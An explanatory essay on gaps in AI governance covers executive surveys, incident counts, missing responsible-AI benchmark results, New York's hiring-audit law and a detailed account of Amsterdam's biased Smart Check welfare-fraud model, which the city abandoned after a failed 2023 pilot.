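In September 2026 the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) published a survey of senior AI executives and concluded that oversight was not keeping pace with autonomous AI. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) gives the main figures. The 202 respondents worked for American public companies worth more than $1 billion, and 98% said their company had a formal AI governance policy. But 47% said their company had at some point bypassed its governance to meet a deployment deadline, a figure also reported in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026). About half of the companies testing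 or using AI agents had not updated their rules to cover them, and 26% of respondents said they could not detect unauthorised agents in their own systems.

"At some point" is a low bar, because a company that once rushed out a chatbot counts the same as one that ignores its rules every month. The wording also matters in a poll of technology companies that EY (2026) published in March, in which 85% of leaders put speed to market ahead of "exhaustive" vetting. Few managers in any industry would choose exhaustive vetting of anything. Two other results from that poll are more worrying. More than half of the AI projects that individual departments ran (52%) had no formal approval or oversight, and only half of the companies let their ethics and governance leaders halt an unsafe project, according to Quinn, in *Are Tech Leaders Prioritising AI Speed Over Safety?*

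All these figures depend on what executives know and are willing to admit. For example, executives can't report unauthorised agents they haven't detected. In an earlier survey, EY (2025) asked senior executives to identify the right controls for five AI risks, and on average only 12% answered correctly. Chief risk officers did slightly worse, at 11%. EY decided which answers were right, but the result suggests that many of the people rating their company's safeguards don't know much about them.

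The surveys also differ on how common AI incidents are. In EY's September survey, 36% of respondents said their company had had an AI incident with material negative effects, compared with 8% in McKinsey's survey. EY asked only large American companies, and the two firms may have counted different things as incidents. Neither figure can show how common incidents are in general.

McKinsey and EY both sell advice on governing AI, and EY also sells formal reviews of other companies' controls. A survey showing that companies have policies but weak controls is good advertising for both firms. That is a reason to be cautious about their questions and headlines, but not to assume the figures are false. The 47% is more credible than the 98% because it was embarrassing to admit.

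Companies' public documents are less flattering than the 98% figure. According to Fierce Network's *AI governance gap widens as enterprises race to deploy agentic AI*, a study of company disclosures known as AICDI found that 87% of companies had not publicly committed to any named framework for governing AI. Only 12.4% said they had a policy to ensure human oversight of AI systems. These findings don't contradict the 98% figure, because a company can have a good policy without publishing it, but outsiders can't check unpublished policies.

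### What outsiders can count

The AI Incident Database, which collects cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The annual number stayed below 100 until 2022. People often cite this rise as evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous or that responsible AI isn't working.

Recorded AI incidents rose by 55% in 2025, but unlike Waymo's crash rates, this count isn't adjusted for how much people used the technology. If people used AI twice as much as in 2024, recorded incidents per use fell by 22%. Nobody has a reliable figure for total use, and it isn't clear what unit to measure it in, since a chat about dinner and a decision about someone's job don't carry the same risk.

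The count also depends on how incidents are collected. Human editors review each case for the database, which covers English-language news and prominent incidents best. An OECD monitor automatically collects incidents from news in many languages. It counted 435 in January 2026, more than the database recorded in all of 2025. The shopper with the declined card would appear in neither unless a journalist reported her case.

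Many of the incidents are also weak evidence of whether a company behaved responsibly. Of the three examples that Stanford HAI describes, two involve criminals who used AI to impersonate a Chinese actor and a bankrupt American fabric retailer. The third clearly concerns a developer's choices. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, praised Adolf Hitler and produced other hateful posts shortly after an update relaxed its safety filters.

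Developers could make their record on responsible AI easier to judge by publishing results on benchmarks (standard sets of tests), as they readily do for abilities such as coding and mathematics. Stanford HAI looked for seven leading models' published results on nine benchmarks related to responsible AI, covering areas such as reliance on stereotypes, factual accuracy and help with harmful requests. It found no results for most combinations of model and benchmark, and only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two benchmarks.

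Developers run their own tests but usually don't report the results in a form that outsiders can compare, so the gaps don't show that they failed to test these models, which they have since replaced. Stanford HAI also points out that a good measure of fairness for a hiring tool may be useless for a medical one. That explains the missing bias results better than the missing results on harmful requests, because much the same test for harmful requests can be used on any chatbot.

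Companies are also disclosing less, according to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 on what they publish. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall comes from a change in method, because the 2025 index used new indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. Developers disclose least about training data, computing power and what happens after a model's release. Outsiders most need the post-release information to judge whether responsible practices work.

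### Whether the tools work

Companies have many tools for responsible AI, including checklists, templates for documenting data and software that measures fairness. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37 publications that discuss evaluations of 27 such tools. Most of the evaluations tested how easily people could use the tool, usually with a few participants in a laboratory. Few tested whether using the tool caused the change its designers wanted.

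Suppose a company introduces a template for documenting training data, partly to stop employees from misusing the data. Researchers might need only an afternoon to test its usability by asking some engineers to fill it in and seeing where they get stuck. To test its effectiveness, they would have to count the cases of misuse in teams that used the template and in similar teams that did not. That might take years, and the company would have little reason to give outsiders the access they need.

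Berman and colleagues contrast this with education, where a US government body reviews the evidence on whether teaching methods improve results. Schools vary at least as much as software companies do, so the variety of companies does little to justify the lack of tests. A better justification is that many aims of responsible AI have no agreed measure, whereas schools have exam results.

The review covered only public documents. Companies may have done better evaluations in private, but those would not help a customer or regulator choose a tool. Berman and colleagues have developed such tools themselves, which makes their conclusion more credible. Their review does not establish whether the tools work, because hardly anyone has tested this. The later review by Deng and colleagues found few controlled experiments, which suggests that little has changed.

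### New York's hiring-audit law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and tell candidates about the tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave many decisions to the auditor, including what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The law doesn't set a score that a tool must reach, so it allows an employer to publish a bad result and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

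Few employers published anything. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 audits in the law's first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18.

That is less than 5%, but the other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool. Others may have decided that the law didn't cover their tool, a judgement largely left to employers. For example, an employer whose managers glance at each score before rejecting anyone might argue that the software only gives advice. Wright and colleagues used the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

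The city agency responsible for enforcement had the same difficulty. New York's state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and found the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that his staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, while the agency had found one. The comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), described particular trouble with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor published an audit. Candidates who don't know that software screened them have no reason to complain about it, so a complaints system is least likely to catch employers that don't disclose their use of AI.

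The agency has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city's oversight of its own AI use is not much stricter. In August, City & State (2026) reported on another of DiNapoli's audits, which found that the city relied on its departments to report which AI tools they used and that some risk assessments were voluntary.

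The law probably produced some public audits that would not exist otherwise. Audits were compulsory, but the law let employers decide whether they needed one and did not require anyone to act on the results.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam tried much harder. Starting in 2019, its welfare department developed Smart Check, a model for deciding which benefit applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of the project in June 2025. The fullest account is MIT Technology Review's article, which appears as the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

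City officials knew the risks from the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch government used an algorithm to look for fraud and falsely accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each application for social assistance and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The Smart Check model was meant to take over the first screening, so that the city could investigate fewer people and find more real errors among those it did investigate. It was also meant to protect applicants from debt, according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), since people who receive too much have to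 pay it back. The city estimated that the model could keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

The safeguards included most of what guidance on responsible AI recommends:

- The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefit claims. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes.
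- They chose a type of model that lets people see how each fact affects the score.
- The city assessed the effects on data protection and human rights, and consulted academics.
- The model could only recommend an investigation. According to Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the system, one employee checked the recommendation, another investigated and a third made the final decision. Staff also received training on how to use the model's output in their work.

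The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, first heard about the city's plan in the autumn of 2021. Its objections led the city to use fewer facts about each applicant and to leave out age. After two more meetings the members still opposed the project, and in March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". They called it disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

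Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the later pilot, thought there was "too much emotion" in the council for it ever to agree, but the council's argument about proportion was sound. Caseworkers flagged about 7% of applicants for investigation. If 3% of applicants are fraudulent, at least four in every seven flagged at that rate have committed no fraud, even if the screening catches every fraudster. Investigating those four can still be useful, because it may find honest mistakes, but they have to go through an investigation all the same.

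### Bias before and after the correction

In May 2022 Amsterdam tested its first welfare fraud model on about a year of recent applications. Investigators checked the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The city had to choose a measure of fairness to judge the results. Lighthouse Reports calculated several such measures for the original model in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

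| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Share of the group that it flagged wrongly | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among people who did not merit investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Share of flagged people who did not merit investigation | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the last measure and non-Dutch applicants worse by the others, which is the same conflict as in the COMPAS dispute. The city decided to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one.

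The city also measured its caseworkers by the same standard, which organisations rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers were biased too, but in the opposite direction, as they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women.

Smart Check didn't use nationality, so the bias must have come from the other facts about applicants and the records of 3,400 past investigations used to train it. To correct it, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among people who had merited investigation, they gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to the others. Among people who had not, they did the reverse. This weakened the link in the data between a non-Western background and a faulty application.

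The correction seemed to work. The model now wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the developers had corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was still more likely to wrongly flag men than women, and that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had grown. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the model could still be unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women.

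### The live pilot

The city then piloted the model on real applications for a few months in 2023, from April to July according to the register, or from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model screened nearly 1,600 applications, and this time the investigations had consequences.

It failed on both of the city's main criteria. It sent more people for investigation than before, although it was meant to send fewer, and it was no better than caseworkers at identifying which applications needed investigating. The bias had also returned in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

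The model's training data may explain the excess of investigations. More than half of the past cases used for training had merited investigation, a far higher share than among ordinary applicants, and a model trained on such cases tends to flag too many people. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the score at which the model flagged someone.

The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of all applicants. A gap of 22% would then mean about 88 wrongly flagged women and 72 wrongly flagged men. Even if the model treated men and women equally, a gap at least that large would occur by chance nearly one time in five. If the model wrongly flagged more people, chance becomes a less likely explanation. The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain. MIT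 Technology Review describes a human reviewing the same applications, but according to Lighthouse Reports the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could compare it only with their earlier work.

De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to improve it. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

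### Whether responsible practice failed in Amsterdam

De Zwart thinks it did. In his view, the city used every tool that responsible AI recommends and still went ahead with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea", because nobody can fairly judge citizens by data on what other people did in the past. The timing supports him. In March 2022, two months before the first bias test, the Participation Council told the city to stop, but the city did not decide to do so until 20 months later. In the meantime it spent a lot of money and put some applicants through needless investigations. The corrected model had passed its bias test, which gave the team confidence, but the pilot did not justify that confidence.

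The opposite reading is that the practice worked because it stopped a bad system early. Amsterdam decided beforehand what it would measure, found that the model fell short and gave it up after 1,600 applications. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its own welfare-fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. It suspended the model only after journalists had found bias against women, parents and people who weren't native speakers of Dutch. Amsterdam, by contrast, gave journalists its code as soon as they asked.

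The two readings concern different questions. The bias tests and the pilot could show fairly well whether this model was fair and useful, but not whether the city should profile people who apply for welfare at all. The Participation Council raised that second question but had no power to decide it. The elected city council had a claim to decide it, but its members heard about the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, said the council was "being informed" rather than asked. She also wondered whether the money could have paid for staff to talk to people who needed help.

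Experts still disagree about whether governments should use algorithms to detect fraud. Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed for Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, considers it nearly impossible to prevent all algorithmic discrimination, partly because people can only establish it after it has happened. She finds it difficult to say whether governments should stop, and suggests that preventing fraud might be better. De Zwart asked why Amsterdam didn't build a model to find people who are entitled to benefits but haven't applied. Such a model could also be biased, but its mistakes would be less frightening for the person who received a letter.

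After Amsterdam stopped the project, the welfare office went back to relying on caseworkers, whom the city's own test had found to be biased against women and Dutch people. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". The ethics consultant Jiahao Chen asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. There is reason to be stricter with software, because one model would screen every application in the city, but that doesn't excuse ignoring a bias the city has already measured. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the process and then postponed it several times.

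### Paperwork and judgement

IJmker also worried that the city's many protocols had distracted it from questions such as what counts as bias and when profiling is justified. These involve politics and ethics, she said, and "that's something you cannot put into a checkbox". Many critics say the same about responsible AI in general, that people fill in forms instead of judging whether a system is right.

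The AICDI study, as quoted by Fierce Network, found that companies mentioned policies and committees in their disclosures more often than "evidence of operational controls". New York required employers to publish audits but not to meet any standard in them. Amsterdam's officials had several approvals when they launched a model that didn't work. After its last update in September 2025, their public register entry listed the model as out of use but still repeated claims from before the pilot that it was fairer than the existing process and better than staff at choosing whom to investigate.

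EY's September survey, by contrast, suggests that reviews often change what companies do. When companies formally reviewed an AI deployment, 92% found problems, and according to Neely the reviews then changed decisions about deployment. EY sells such reviews, so it had a reason to want this result. A changed decision could also mean anything from a cancelled project to a two-week delay, and companies may send their most doubtful projects for review. Even so, if reviews were usually a formality, far fewer would probably find problems.

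The two sets of evidence are consistent if a review's effect depends on whether it can produce a result unfavourable to the project and whether someone will act on that result. Amsterdam's pilot stopped Smart Check after impact assessments had not, because the pilot produced figures that could turn out badly and Groot Wassink had to defend them in public. In the half of technology companies where governance leaders can't halt a project, a reviewer may find the same sort of problem and achieve no more than a written record of it.

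The objection also holds only if the judgement that paperwork replaces was good. Amsterdam's caseworkers had used their own judgement for years, and the city measured their bias only because it needed a baseline for its software. The result did not surprise Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, who said the council had always told the city that the old process was discriminatory.
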